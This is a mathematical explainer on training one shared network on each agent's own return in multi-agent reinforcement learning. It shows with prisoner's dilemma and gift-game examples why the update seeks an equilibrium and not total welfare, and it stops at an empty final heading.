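# Training one shared network on each agent's own return: why the update seeks an equilibrium and not the common good

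## What is trained, and whose return does each action get credit for?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts on its surroundings, called the environment, and receives numerical rewards. A training algorithm then changes the agent so that actions that led to high reward become more frequent. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, such as robots in a warehouse, share one environment, and each agent's reward can depend on what the others do. Often a single neural network picks the actions for all the agents, and training updates its weights using experience from all of them.

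A single agent has one stream of reward, but several copies of a network have several, so the designer of the training must decide whether to judge an action by the reward of the copy that took it or by the reward of the whole group. The choice matters in games where an action can be good by one measure and bad by the other. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma.

### Policy, return and the policy gradient

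A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in every situation the agent may meet. The policy is now usually a neural network, whose weights θ determine those probabilities. In the basic cycle described in *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), the policy chooses an action, the environment sends back an observation and a reward, and the agent uses the observation to choose its next action. The return R is the sum of the rewards in one episode (one play of a game from start to finish), usually with later rewards counting somewhat less. Training adjusts the weights to increase the expected return.

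Gradient ascent, the usual way to train a network, needs to know how the expected return would change if each weight moved a little. The return, however, comes out of an environment whose workings the trainer often does not know and cannot differentiate. What rescues the calculation is that the weights affect the return through one channel only, the probabilities of the actions. Write p(τ) for the probability of a complete episode τ, and ∇ for the derivatives with respect to the weights. Then the gradient of the expected return is the sum of ∇p(τ) · R(τ) over all possible episodes. Since ∇p = p · ∇log p, the same sum is an average of ∇log p(τ) · R(τ) over episodes that the policy itself produces. The probability of an episode is a product of action probabilities and environment probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they do not contain θ. What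 remains is

gradient of expected return = E[ R · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ]

where π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) is the probability that the policy gives to the action aₜ taken at step t in situation sₜ, and E is the average over episodes. A trainer can estimate every part of this by running the policy and recording what happens. Statisticians call the factor ∇log π the score function, hence the name score-function gradient. REINFORCE, the algorithm that Williams published in 1992, takes a step along this estimate after each sampled episode. In words: raise the log-probability of each action taken, in proportion to the return that followed it.

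A case with two levers makes the rule concrete. Lever A always pays 2 and lever B always pays 1. One weight θ controls the probability p of pulling A through the logistic function, a smooth curve from 0 to 1. The score is then 1 − p after a pull of A and −p after a pull of B, and the expected update is

p · 2 · (1 − p) + (1 − p) · 1 · (−p) = p(1 − p) · (2 − 1).

The average update depends on the two payments only through their difference. A pull of B raises B's probability a little, because its return is positive, but pulls of A have a larger effect in the opposite direction, so the weight increases until the policy almost always pulls A.

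The individual steps are noisy. At p = ½ they are +1 after A and −0.5 after B, for an average of +0.25. If the trainer first subtracts 1.5 from every return, the step is +0.25 after either lever. The subtracted number is called a baseline. Murphy shows that a baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the expected update unchanged and can greatly reduce the noise. Nearly all practical algorithms use one. They also tend to credit each action only with the rewards that came after it, since an action cannot affect earlier rewards.

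### One network in every seat

Agents share weights when one parameter vector θ produces the behaviour of all of them. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Terry, Hari and colleagues, 2020) defines the method as one learning algorithm that acts on behalf of every agent and updates one collective policy. *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues, 2020) describes how the trainer combines the agents' experience. After an episode with n agents, the trainer has n records, each a sequence of one agent's observations, actions and rewards. It pools these records and computes the gradient as though a single policy had been run in n separate episodes.

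Copies that share weights can still act differently. They may receive different observations, and designers often add the agent's number or role to its input so that the network can respond differently for each agent. Even with identical inputs, a randomised policy samples each copy's action separately.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook by Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), gives two advantages of sharing one network. The number of parameters stays constant however many agents there are, and every agent's experience improves the same weights. The book also gives an example where sharing hurts, in which two agents must go to different landmarks and so cannot both follow the same policy. Adding the agent's number to the input solves this in theory but may not in practice.

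The practice goes back to two 2016 papers by Foerster and colleagues, *Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks* and *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which tied the weights of all agents' networks. Gupta and colleagues used it in 2017 with several algorithms, including a policy-gradient method. It is now common in training language models by self-play, which trains a policy in games against current or earlier copies of itself. *SPELL* (2025) divides language-model self-play into work that trains several models side by side and work in which one model takes every role. Shared weights, in the sense used here, belong to the second kind.

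*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains one language model to play both sides of noughts and crosses, a small poker game and a negotiation game. The prompt specifies which player the model is. Because the model plays against itself, its opponent improves whenever it does. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) also trains one model in both roles, but in a different setting. Its algorithm adds the loss for one role to a weighted loss for the other and takes one gradient step on a single parameter vector.

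### Two ways to assign credit

Pooling the records leaves open which number multiplies each agent's score. Let Sᵢ be the sum of ∇log π over all the actions that agent i took in an episode. This is the direction in which to move θ so as to make those actions more probable. Let Rᵢ be agent i's own return and let W = R₁ + … + Rₙ be the total over all agents. The two rules are

own-return update: Σᵢ Rᵢ · Sᵢ

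sum-of-returns update: Σᵢ W · Sᵢ

Both rules use the same episodes and scores, and update the same weights. The own-return rule raises the probability of an agent's actions in proportion to that agent's return, while the sum-of-returns rule uses the total return of all agents, including rewards that went only to others. Vadori and colleagues use the own-return rule and divide by n, which changes the length of the step but not its direction. Liu and colleagues also use the own-return rule. Their gradient multiplies the scores of each player's turns by that player's return, then adds the results for the two players.

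If all agents always receive the same reward, W is n times Rᵢ and the two updates point the same way, so there is no need to choose whose return to use. Much of the early work used a shared reward. *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the setting of Foerster and colleagues' communication study as fully cooperative, with one global reward for all agents. Vadori and colleagues report that Gupta and colleagues' agents also maximised a joint reward.

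Zero-sum games are the opposite extreme. One player's gain is the other's loss, so W is zero in every episode and the sum-of-returns update never changes the weights. Of the two rules, only own-return credit trains the network. The *SPIRAL* games are zero-sum, so own-return credit was a natural choice for Liu and colleagues.

General-sum games, in which the agents' interests partly overlap, lie between these extremes. Parameter sharing can be used in these games too, because the own-return formula doesn't require the agents to have the same objective. Terry and colleagues therefore describe the method too narrowly when they list as a limitation that it applies only to cooperative environments, where the aim is to maximize the total reward of all agents. Vadori and colleagues build on the fact that parameter sharing does not need reward sharing. But once the agents' interests diverge, it is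 no longer obvious what the shared network is being trained towards.

### What one agent gets, and what all of them get

J(θ, φ) denotes the expected return of an agent that uses weights θ while all other agents use weights φ. In training, all agents share the same weights θ, so each one's expected return is J(θ, θ). Keeping the two arguments separate lets us ask what would happen if one agent alone used different weights, even though this never occurs in training.

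A single function J can describe every agent only if the game is symmetric, meaning that an agent's payoff depends on what it and the others do and not on which seat it occupies. Chess is not symmetric, because white moves first, but Vadori and colleagues use it to show how symmetry can be restored. Suppose two people each submit a chess program and a coin toss decides which program plays white. Each person needs a program that plays both colours well, and before the toss both have the same prospects. J is then the average return over the seats an agent may land in. The same averaging works for a language model that plays either role according to its prompt. The roles may still differ in average return, which is why Liu and colleagues and *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) keep a separate baseline for each.

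A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, such that no agent can raise its expected return by switching to another policy while the rest keep theirs. In a symmetric Nash equilibrium all agents use the same policy. If θ* stands for the weights that produce it, the condition is

J(θ*, θ*) ≥ J(θ, θ*) for every θ.

Albrecht and colleagues describe a direct test that freezes the other agents' policies, finds the remaining agent's best reply, and checks whether that reply gets a higher return than the policy being tested. In general, the test must be repeated for each agent. In a symmetric game where every agent uses the same policy, testing one agent is enough.

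Welfare is the sum of all agents' expected returns. For n agents on the same weights it equals n · J(θ, θ), so the best shared policy for the group is the one that maximises J(θ, θ). The equilibrium condition varies only the first argument of J, whereas maximising welfare varies both together, so an equilibrium policy need not maximise welfare. Every agent can be playing its best reply while all of them do worse than they could, which Albrecht and colleagues list first among the limitations of equilibrium as a goal for learning.

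### The running game

Their example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below differ from theirs but have the same structure, and this version of the game is the running example. Each entry is the payoff to the agent whose action labels the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
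| **Agent defects** | 4 | 1 |

If the other agent cooperates, an agent gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other agent defects, it gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting therefore gives an agent 1 more whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, since an agent that cooperates with any positive probability could gain by cooperating less. Yet mutual cooperation gives each agent 3, while mutual defection gives each 1, so total welfare is 6 under cooperation and 2 under defection.

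Suppose one copy of the network cooperates in this game and the other defects, so their returns are 0 and 4 respectively. The own-return rule multiplies the score of the cooperative action by 0 and that of the defection by 4, so this episode reinforces only defection. The sum-of-returns rule multiplies both scores by 4.

Training may still not find what is best for both copies together, even though they share weights, see the same thing and have the same probabilities. Both copies get 3 if the network is certain to cooperate and 1 if it is certain to defect. The payoffs of 4 and 0, which make defection attractive, arise only when the network randomises and its two draws differ. Any change to one copy is also a change to the other, so neither can learn to exploit an opponent whose weights stay fixed.

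## What does the summed update follow, and what does it leave out?

Changing the shared weights affects an agent's return in two ways, by changing how that agent acts and by changing how all the others act. The own-return update includes only the first effect. This follows from the chain rule, and the same split appears when one multiplies out the terms of a single sampled episode.

### Own effect and cross effect

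In a symmetric game for two agents, welfare on shared weights is 2J(θ, θ). The weights appear twice in J(θ, θ), once for the agent whose return it is and once for the other agent. By the chain rule, the derivative is the sum of the derivatives through each appearance. Write ∇₁J for the derivative in the first argument with the second fixed, and ∇₂J for the derivative in the second argument with the first fixed, both at the point (θ, θ). Then

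gradient of welfare = 2(∇₁J + ∇₂J).

The own effect, ∇₁J, is the change in an agent's return when only its own weights change. The cross effect, ∇₂J, is the change in that agent's return when only the other copy's weights change.

To find what the own-return update does on average, let the two agents have different weights for a moment, θ for agent 1 and φ for agent 2. The score-function derivation then applies with one change. Agent 2's action probabilities contain φ and not θ, so differentiating with respect to θ removes them along with the environment's. Only agent 1's score remains:

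∇₁J = E[R₁ · S₁].

Now set φ equal to θ again. The right-hand side is the average of the first term of the own-return update, and by symmetry the second term, R₂ · S₂, has the same average. Therefore

expected own-return update = 2∇₁J.

So the update treats the other agent as part of the environment. The factor 2 changes only the length of the step, but the missing ∇₂J can change its direction.

It can even turn an improvement into a loss. With a small step size η, the weights of both copies move by 2η∇₁J, and each agent's return changes by approximately

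2η(∇₁J · ∇₁J + ∇₁J · ∇₂J).

The first product is a squared length, so it can't be negative. The second is negative whenever the cross effect points against the own effect. If the second is also larger in magnitude, the step lowers every agent's return, even though it would have raised the return of any one agent taking it alone. This happens in the prisoner's dilemma.

### The products that own-return credit drops

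Written out for two agents, the sum-of-returns update is

(S₁ + S₂)(R₁ + R₂) = R₁S₁ + R₂S₂ + R₂S₁ + R₁S₂.

The first two products are the own-return update. Each of the last two multiplies one agent's score by the other agent's return. Repeating the derivation above, but differentiating with respect to φ, gives E[R₁ · S₂] = ∇₂J. The last two products therefore add up to 2∇₂J on average, and the own-return update leaves them out.

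These products don't usually average to zero, because agent 2's return depends on what agent 1 did. The average of R₂ · S₁ is the covariance between R₂ and S₁, and it is zero only if a small change in agent 1's policy makes no difference to agent 2's expected return. A baseline is harmless because it has nothing to do with the action. Action probabilities always sum to one, so a rise in some means a fall in others, and a score multiplied by a number unrelated to the action therefore averages to zero.

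A small game isolates the effect. Each of two agents can press a button that gives the other agent a reward of 1 and doesn't change its own reward. The shared network presses with probability p, which is the logistic function of a single weight. An agent's return depends only on whether the other agent presses, so the own effect is zero, while the cross effect is p(1 − p). Welfare is 2p, so the best shared policy is to always press.

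Under own-return credit there are three cases:

- Both agents press. Each has return 1 and score 1 − p, so the weight rises by 2(1 − p).
- One agent presses. It earns nothing, and the other earns 1 in an episode in which it did not press. The weight falls by p.
- Neither presses, and nothing changes.

The first case has probability p² and the second 2p(1 − p), so the average step is 2p²(1 − p) − 2p²(1 − p) = 0. Episodes in which both agents press make pressing more likely, but episodes in which one agent receives a gift without giving one cancel this effect on average, so the weight wanders at random. If each agent is instead credited with the sum of the returns, the average step is 2p(1 − p), and the network learns to press.

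The two copies have identical weights but sample their actions separately, so one can press when the other doesn't. Those episodes push the update away from pressing, so training may not find what benefits both copies.

With n agents, welfare is nJ(θ, θ) and its gradient is n(∇₁J + ∇₂J), where ∇₂J is now the gradient with respect to the weights of all n − 1 other copies, varied together. The expected own-return update is n∇₁J. When estimated from samples, the sum-of-returns update contains n² products of a score and a return, and own-return credit keeps n of them, or 10 out of 100 with ten agents. This count doesn't measure the size of the dropped terms, which may be small if agents seldom meet. But in games where each action affects every agent, the cross effect grows with the number of agents. If the button gives a reward of 1 to every other agent, the cross effect is (n − 1)p(1 − p), and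 the own effect is still zero.

### One agent improves while the others stay put

Vadori and colleagues proved the general version of this result in 2020, for agents that may differ in type and see only part of the situation. Since the agents differ, one function J no longer describes them all. Let Vᵢ(π₁, π₂) be the expected return of agent i when it uses policy π₁ and every other agent uses π₂, and let V̂ be the average of Vᵢ over all agents, or equivalently the expected return of an agent picked at random. Their Proposition 1 is

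expected pooled update = ∇₁V̂(π_θ, π_θ),

the gradient of V̂ in its first argument only. The proof has two steps. Each agent's term in the pooled update is the sensitivity of that agent's return to its own policy while the rest stay on π_θ, a fact that they take from earlier work and that generalises the derivation above. The average of these gradients is then the gradient of the average.

In the proposition's picture of a training step, all agents start on the current policy. One agent, picked at random, changes its policy slightly to raise its own return while the others keep the old one. Every agent then adopts the new policy. Using the experience of all n agents instead of one random agent makes the estimate less noisy but doesn't change the direction it estimates.

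Two remarks in a later version help show what weight sharing contributes. In *Towards Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning driven Over-The-Counter Market Simulations*, Vadori, Ardon and colleagues (2022) apply the proposition to simulated currency dealers who share a policy. They note that adding a critic, a second network that estimates returns to reduce noise, does not change the result. The critic must estimate the agent's own return, because estimating the group's would bring the cross effect back. They also consider the case in which each agent has a separate block of weights inside θ. The pooled update then reduces to independent policy gradient, in which each agent follows the gradient of its own return without regard to the others.

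Independent learners also ignore the cross effect, so weight sharing is not the cause. Each agent's contribution to the update is computed as if the other agents' policies were fixed. When two agents have separate weights, this assumption is true of agent 1's update taken alone, because that update leaves agent 2's policy unchanged. Sharing weights makes the assumption false every time, because each agent's contribution changes every agent's policy.

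Martin and Sandholm (2025) deliberately use the same update in *Solving Infinite-Player Games with Player-to-Strategy Networks* to find approximate Nash equilibria of games with infinitely many players. Giving each player a separate set of weights is impossible in such games, so they train one network that takes a description of a player as input and outputs that player's strategy. The classical method for finding equilibria, simultaneous gradient ascent, changes each player's strategy in the direction that raises that player's payoff while the other strategies are held constant. Its formula doesn't make sense unchanged for a shared network, because no weights belong to only one player.

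Their replacement, the Shared-Parameter Simultaneous Gradient, first makes a copy, r, of the current network s. The algorithm picks a player at random, lets r choose that player's strategy and s choose everyone else's, and computes the chosen player's payoff. It then differentiates this payoff with respect to r alone and scales the result to account for the total mass of players. Although r and s hold the same numbers, they are different variables, and Martin and Sandholm illustrate the point with the function xy². At x = y = 1, its derivative is 1 with respect to x and 2 with respect to y. Replacing y with x before differentiating gives x³, whose derivative at x = 1 is 3, the sum of the two. In the terms used here, 1 is the own effect, 2 is the cross effect, and 3 is the gradient of the shared return.

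One of the test games, in which a continuum of firms choose how much to produce, shows what the method omits. The market price is 2 − 1.8Q, where Q is total output. No single firm is large enough to move the price, so the effect of producing one more unit on a firm's own profit is the price minus its cost per unit. Differentiating the firms' total profit instead gives an additional term, −1.8Q, because extra output lowers the price of all sales. The Shared-Parameter Simultaneous Gradient correctly leaves this term out, since it is meant to find the competitive outcome. The term would be needed to maximize the firms' joint profit.

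The same construction occurs in training language models on preferences, where two policies each answer a prompt and the payoff is the probability that a judge prefers one answer to the other. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines the objective against an arbitrary fixed competitor, then takes one gradient step with the current policy in the competitor's place. Because the differentiation comes before the substitution, the gradient is the own effect.

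### The other agent may still react

Holding the other copy fixed means holding its policy fixed, that is, the rule by which it responds to what it sees. Its actions can still change a great deal. J(θ, φ) is the return of a complete episode, so if agent 1 does something unusual early on, agent 2 may respond to it later with its existing weights. The own effect includes whatever this response does to agent 1's return.

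Consider a game with two moves. The first agent may give a gift, which costs it 1 and is worth 3 to the second agent. The second agent sees the gift and may repay it, again at a cost of 1 and with a benefit of 3 to the other. A coin toss decides who moves first, and the network knows which seat it occupies. Suppose it gives with probability g and repays a gift with probability r. The expected return of an agent with probabilities (g, r) facing one with (g′, r′) is

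½ · g(3r′ − 1) + ½ · g′(3 − r).

Differentiating with respect to the agent's own g and then setting the two copies equal again gives ½(3r − 1), which is positive when r exceeds 1/3. Own-return credit can thus train the network to be generous, because the giver's return includes the repayment that the gift brings later in the same episode.

The derivative of an agent's return with respect to its own r is −½g, because repayment comes at the end of the game and brings the repaying agent nothing later. Own-return credit therefore lowers r. Because the copies share weights, this also lowers r′, the probability that the other copy repays, and each unit fall in r′ reduces the agent's return by 3g/2. The update omits this cross effect. With shared weights, the return is g(1 + r), which increases in both g and r.

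If r starts above 1/3, the update at first raises giving while lowering the repayments that make giving worthwhile. Once r falls below 1/3, giving declines too. Each step uses the current value of r correctly but does not account for the fact that the same step lowers r in the other copy.

### Differentiating through both copies

One line of code can determine whether modern training software computes the own effect or the full gradient. The software differentiates a result automatically, following every path by which the weights influenced it. If the programmer computes an agent's expected payoff with both players on θ, which is easy in a small matrix game, the software returns the full gradient, ∇₁J + ∇₂J. To get only the own effect, ∇₁J, the programmer must apply a stop-gradient to the opponent's copy of θ, so that the software treats its values as constants when differentiating.

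With sampled episodes, the return is a plain number that the software doesn't differentiate, so the effects included in the update depend on whose log-probabilities the programmer multiplies by that return. Multiplying agent 1's return by agent 1's log-probabilities gives the own effect. Using the log-probabilities of *both* agents adds the cross effect, even though only agent 1's reward appears in the code.

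Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Best Response Shaping*, use the second form deliberately. Their main method trains an agent against an opponent that approximates the best reply to it. Agents trained in this way tend to exploit the opponent's willingness to give in, and don't learn to cooperate with themselves. The method therefore adds a self-play step, in which the agent plays its own copy and the update multiplies the first player's return by the scores of both. In an appendix they prove that, in a symmetric game, this is equivalent to self-play with shared rewards. The key is that two players with the same policy have the same expected return whatever the weights are. Hence

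E[R₁(S₁ + S₂)] = ½ · E[(R₁ + R₂)(S₁ + S₂)],

and the right-hand side is half the sum-of-returns update.

In a six-round prisoner's dilemma where agents see the previous moves, agents trained with the additional step learned to cooperate first and then copy the opponent's last move. Agents trained without it also learned to copy, but they opened with defection, so two of them playing each other never started cooperating. Both groups also trained against the best-reply opponent, so the comparison measures what the cross effect adds to that method, not what it would achieve alone.

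Aghajohari and colleagues show that the gradient through both copies is zero in symmetric zero-sum games. The return is zero for every θ when the players share weights, so the own effect and the cross effect are equal and opposite. Martin and Sandholm likewise observe that naive differentiation with shared parameters would pull the weights equally hard in both directions. This suggests that a forgotten stop-gradient is easy to notice in a zero-sum game, because nothing is learned. In a general-sum game, the network still learns, but towards welfare, and the resulting cooperation might be mistaken for a discovery about self-interested agents.

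Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, describe a related failure that no stop-gradient would fix. They analyse GRPO, a training algorithm that samples a group of outputs and compares each reward with the group's average. They warn against a set-up in which a language model writes one answer containing a strategy for each side of a zero-sum game. The trainer gives this answer reward r as the row player and −r as the column player, and puts both rewards into the same group. Both rewards multiply the same gradient of the answer's log-probability, so their contributions cancel in every sample. Any penalty for straying from the original model still affects the weights, but the game does not.

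The cancellation occurs because the two credit rules coincide when both players' behaviour comes from a single draw. S₁ and S₂ are then the same quantity S, so the own-return update R₁S₁ + R₂S₂ becomes (R₁ + R₂)S, which gives credit for the total return. The rules differ only if the copies act through separate draws, and Nie and colleagues accordingly restrict their result to the case where one output serves both roles.

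### Which baselines are safe

A baseline must not depend on the action, so with two players it cannot be their average return in the game just played. Agent 1's action affects agent 2's return, and so it affects the average.

The effect is easy to compute. Subtracting (R₁ + R₂)/2 from R₁ leaves (R₁ − R₂)/2, half the amount by which agent 1 beat agent 2. The expected update for the two agents together becomes

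∇₁J − ∇₂J.

Subtracting the players' average return brings back the cross effect with the wrong sign, so training rewards an agent as much for harming the other as for helping itself. In the button game, where pressing raises the other agent's return and doesn't change the presser's own, the average step is −p(1 − p), and the network learns never to press. In a zero-sum game the players' average is always zero, so the subtraction does nothing. Code that works well for poker can therefore change the objective when someone reuses it for a negotiation game.

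Subtracting an average over a large batch is much safer. If the trainer pools both players' returns from M games and subtracts the overall mean, each game contributes only a fraction 1/M of that mean. The expected update per game is 2∇₁J − (∇₁J + ∇₂J)/M, which is the bad case above when M = 1, but the second term is negligible with several hundred games.

Liu and colleagues go further and use a separate baseline for each role. *MARSHAL* (2025), another framework for training language models by self-play on games, also compares each return with the average for the same role. A constant baseline that does not depend on the actions adds noise if it fits a role badly, but it does not bias the gradient. Liu and colleagues are therefore right to describe the gain as a reduction in variance, and *Breaking the Impasse* overstates the problem when it claims that a global baseline leads to biased gradients.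 Role averages have a further advantage when batches are small. The average for agent 1's role includes agent 1's own return from the current game but not agent 2's, so it slightly shortens the expected step without adding a cross effect.

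## What does the update do in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma?

In the running example, the two copies observe nothing before they choose between two actions, so the policy is just the probability p of cooperating. A single weight θ sets p through the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)).

The payoffs also reduce to something simpler than a table of four entries. Whatever the other agent does, cooperating instead of defecting costs an agent 1 and gives the other agent 3. An agent that cooperates with probability p, facing one that cooperates with probability q, therefore has the expected return

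J(p, q) = 1 − p + 3q.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) splits the same game the same way. Defecting gives the defector 1, cooperating gives the opponent 3, and the two amounts add. The own effect is therefore −1 per unit of p and the cross effect is +3, at every value of p.

With two agents, the own-return update is −2 per unit of p and the sum-of-returns update is 2(−1 + 3) = +4. Training changes θ and not p itself, so both figures need multiplying by the slope of the logistic function, p(1 − p):

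expected own-return update: −2p(1 − p)

expected sum-of-returns update: +4p(1 − p)

The expected own-return update does not depend on the gift of 3 that cooperation gives the other agent. With a gift of 300, it would still be −2p(1 − p), although individual steps would be much noisier. With a gift of 0.5, it would also be the same, but it would be good for both agents, because a gift that takes more from the giver than it adds for the recipient lowers welfare.

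### The four outcomes

Let θ start at 0, so p = ½ and all four outcomes are equally likely. The score is +0.5 for an agent that cooperated and −0.5 for one that defected. The table shows the change in θ after one game with a step size of 1. One column shows the own-return rule with a baseline of 2, an agent's average return at this p.

| Agent 1, agent 2 | Returns | Scores | Own-return | Own-return, baseline 2 | Sum-of-returns |
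|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | +0.5, +0.5 | +3 | +1 | +6 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 4 | +0.5, −0.5 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4, 0 | −0.5, +0.5 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | −0.5, −0.5 | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| **Average** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | **−0.5** | **−0.5** | **+1.0** |

Under the plain own-return rule, mutual cooperation produces the largest step in the column, towards more cooperation. Yet cooperation falls on average. Agent 1's contribution, with agent 2's action held fixed, shows why. When agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 adds 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to the weight by cooperating and subtracts 4 × 0.5 = 2 by defecting. When agent 2 defects, agent 1 adds nothing by cooperating and subtracts 0.5 by defecting. In both cases, the push towards defection is larger by 0.5. The return of 3 that reinforces agent 1's cooperation comes entirely from agent 2's cooperation,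 and agent 1 would have received 4 by defecting.

The baseline makes it easier to see which games lower the weight. Mutual cooperation now raises the weight by 1, and so does mutual defection, because a return of 1 is below average and the rule discourages the actions that preceded it. The weight falls only when the two copies happen to draw different actions. This occurs in half of all games and lowers the weight by 2 each time, which outweighs the increase of 1 in the other half.

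Those same games contribute nothing under the sum-of-returns rule. The rule credits their total return of 4 to both the cooperation and the defection, so the two scores cancel.

### Two steps of training

A trainer who averages over a very large batch of games follows the expected update closely. Two steps of size 1 from θ = 0 give:

| | Own-return: p | Own-return: return per agent | Sum-of-returns: p | Sum-of-returns: return per agent |
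|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 2.00 | 0.500 | 2.00 |
| After one step | 0.378 | 1.76 | 0.731 | 2.46 |
| After two steps | 0.275 | 1.55 | 0.856 | 2.71 |

These numbers exactly match Vadori and colleagues' description of a training step, in which one agent improves while the others stay fixed and then everyone copies it. If only one copy had moved from 0.5 to 0.378, its return would have risen from 2.00 to 2.12, and the other copy's would have fallen to 1.63. Because both moved, both got 1.76. In the second step, a copy moving alone would have gone from 1.76 to 1.86, but both moved and ended at 1.55. Each step would raise an agent's return if the other copy stayed fixed, which is the only comparison the update makes. When both copies move, each loses twice what it would have gained by moving alone.

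The steps shrink as p approaches 0 because the factor p(1 − p) shrinks. With steps of this size, p falls below 1% after a little over fifty updates.

Agents with separate weights also learn to defect. In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) analyse a population of independent learners that use REINFORCE without a baseline. Their prisoner's dilemma has a gift b and a cost c, and is the same as the running game when b = 3 and c = 1. They prove that if partners always stay together or always change, the average dynamics lead to pure defection, whatever mixture of policies the population starts with. In simulations with 1,000 agents, they set b = 3 and c = 0.1, making the gift thirty times the cost, and defection still took over under both rules.

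For a single round, a learning rate of 1 and the payoffs of the running game, their equation for one agent's cooperation probability is

dp/dt = −2p²(1 − p)².

When its steps are small, the shared network follows the same equation. Its weight changes at the rate −2p(1 − p), and p changes p(1 − p) times as fast as the weight. The factor of 2 arises here because both agents update the same weight, whereas in Russell and colleagues' setup it arises because each agent has one adjustable number per action and both numbers change. On average, sharing weights therefore has the same effect here as a larger learning rate.

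### Shouldn't identical copies learn to cooperate?

A natural objection is that the copies are the same network, so they must end up behaving alike, and a training process that tries both mutual cooperation and mutual defection should find the better one.

Philosophers have long argued over a version of this reasoning. Oesterheld and colleagues recall that Brams (1975) and Lewis (1979) pointed out the close resemblance between a prisoner's dilemma against a similar opponent and Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when someone has already acted on a prediction of the choice. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) discusses "twins" whose decisions agree either always or only 80% of the time. Under causal decision theory, each twin ignores the link, because its own choice does not cause the other's, and defects. Under functional decision theory, an agent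 chooses as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, so it cooperates if the link is real and strong enough. With the payoffs of the running game and 80% agreement, the expected payoff is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 for cooperating and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 for defecting. The two are equal when the twins agree two-thirds of the time.

But shared weights don't provide this kind of link, because the copies still sample their actions independently. At p = ½, their actions match in half of their games, and a copy is no more likely to face a cooperator when it cooperates than when it defects.

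The update moves the policy away from cooperation even when the copies usually act alike. At p = 0.9 they do so in 82% of games. Mutual cooperation, which happens 81% of the time, raises the weight by 0.6. In the 18% of games where one copy defects alone, the weight falls by 3.6, because defection is improbable and its score is therefore large in magnitude. Mutual defection, at 1%, lowers the weight by 1.8. The average change is −0.18, although about four in five games raise the weight.

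The objection would hold if the draws themselves were linked. Suppose that in a fraction r of games both copies use the same random number, and that in the rest they draw separately. Write a and b for the two actions, with 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection. Agent 1's return is 1 − a + 3b and its score is a − p. Their average product is minus the variance of a, plus three times the covariance of a and b. The variance is p(1 − p) and the covariance is r times that, so for both agents together

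expected own-return update = 2p(1 − p)(3r − 1).

This is positive once r exceeds 1/3. At p = ½, copies with r = 1/3 match in two-thirds of games, the same threshold as in the decision-theoretic calculation. Crediting each copy with its own return can therefore teach copies to cooperate if their actions are correlated beyond what their common probability implies. When the trainer samples each copy's action separately, r is 0.

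Cooperation can also survive if the agents can see how alike they are. In the set-up of Oesterheld and colleagues, each policy receives a noisy measure of its difference from the other policy and cooperates if the measure is at or below a threshold. Let the noise be uniform between 0 and 1, and let both thresholds be 1, so that both agents always cooperate. If one agent lowers its threshold by a small amount d, its probability of cooperating falls by 2d, which raises its return by 2d. The other agent detects the difference and its probability of cooperating falls by d, which lowers the first agent's return by 3d. The deviating agent loses d on balance, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. The deviation is unprofitable because the opponent responds to it, even though the payoffs are unchanged and each agent is still credited only with its own return.

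Training doesn't easily reach this arrangement. In a more complicated version of the dilemma, Oesterheld and colleagues had two networks take turns learning a best response to each other, and over 26 runs the networks generally ended in mutual defection. They then pretrained each network to do well against an exact copy of itself and against random opponents. When a network plays its exact copy, any change to its policy changes both players, so this objective includes the cross effect. After pretraining, the networks settled on partial cooperation in 26 of 28 runs, though they quickly lost some of what they had learned in pretraining.

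One remedy that works for separate learners fails for agents that share weights. Russell and colleagues also consider a rule that keeps two agents together only after both have cooperated and otherwise gives them new partners. In episodes of two rounds, cooperation initially grows if b times the variance of the cooperation probabilities across the population exceeds 2c. The variance matters because keeping a cooperative partner helps only if a new one might be worse. Separate learners that start out identical can drift apart through the noise of training, and in the simulations a high learning rate produced enough variance for a cooperative cluster to form. Agents that share weights always have the same cooperation probability p, so the variance is zero and every partner is equally good. The rule therefore cannot give cooperation an advantage in this model, where the policy has no memory.

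*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) provides some evidence from a larger system. Weng and Lee placed 900 agents on a grid, gave them one network and individual rewards, and had each play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with its four neighbours. Cooperation collapsed as random exploration in training increased. The collapse was milder when they split the agents at random into ten groups, each with its own network. One would expect the opposite if sharing weights sustained cooperation. The experiment doesn't test the formulas above, because the agents could see their neighbours' last moves and the network learned to estimate the value of each action instead of following a policy gradient. Weng and Lee attribute the collapse more to the network's internal representations than to the payoffs.

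### What the update climbs

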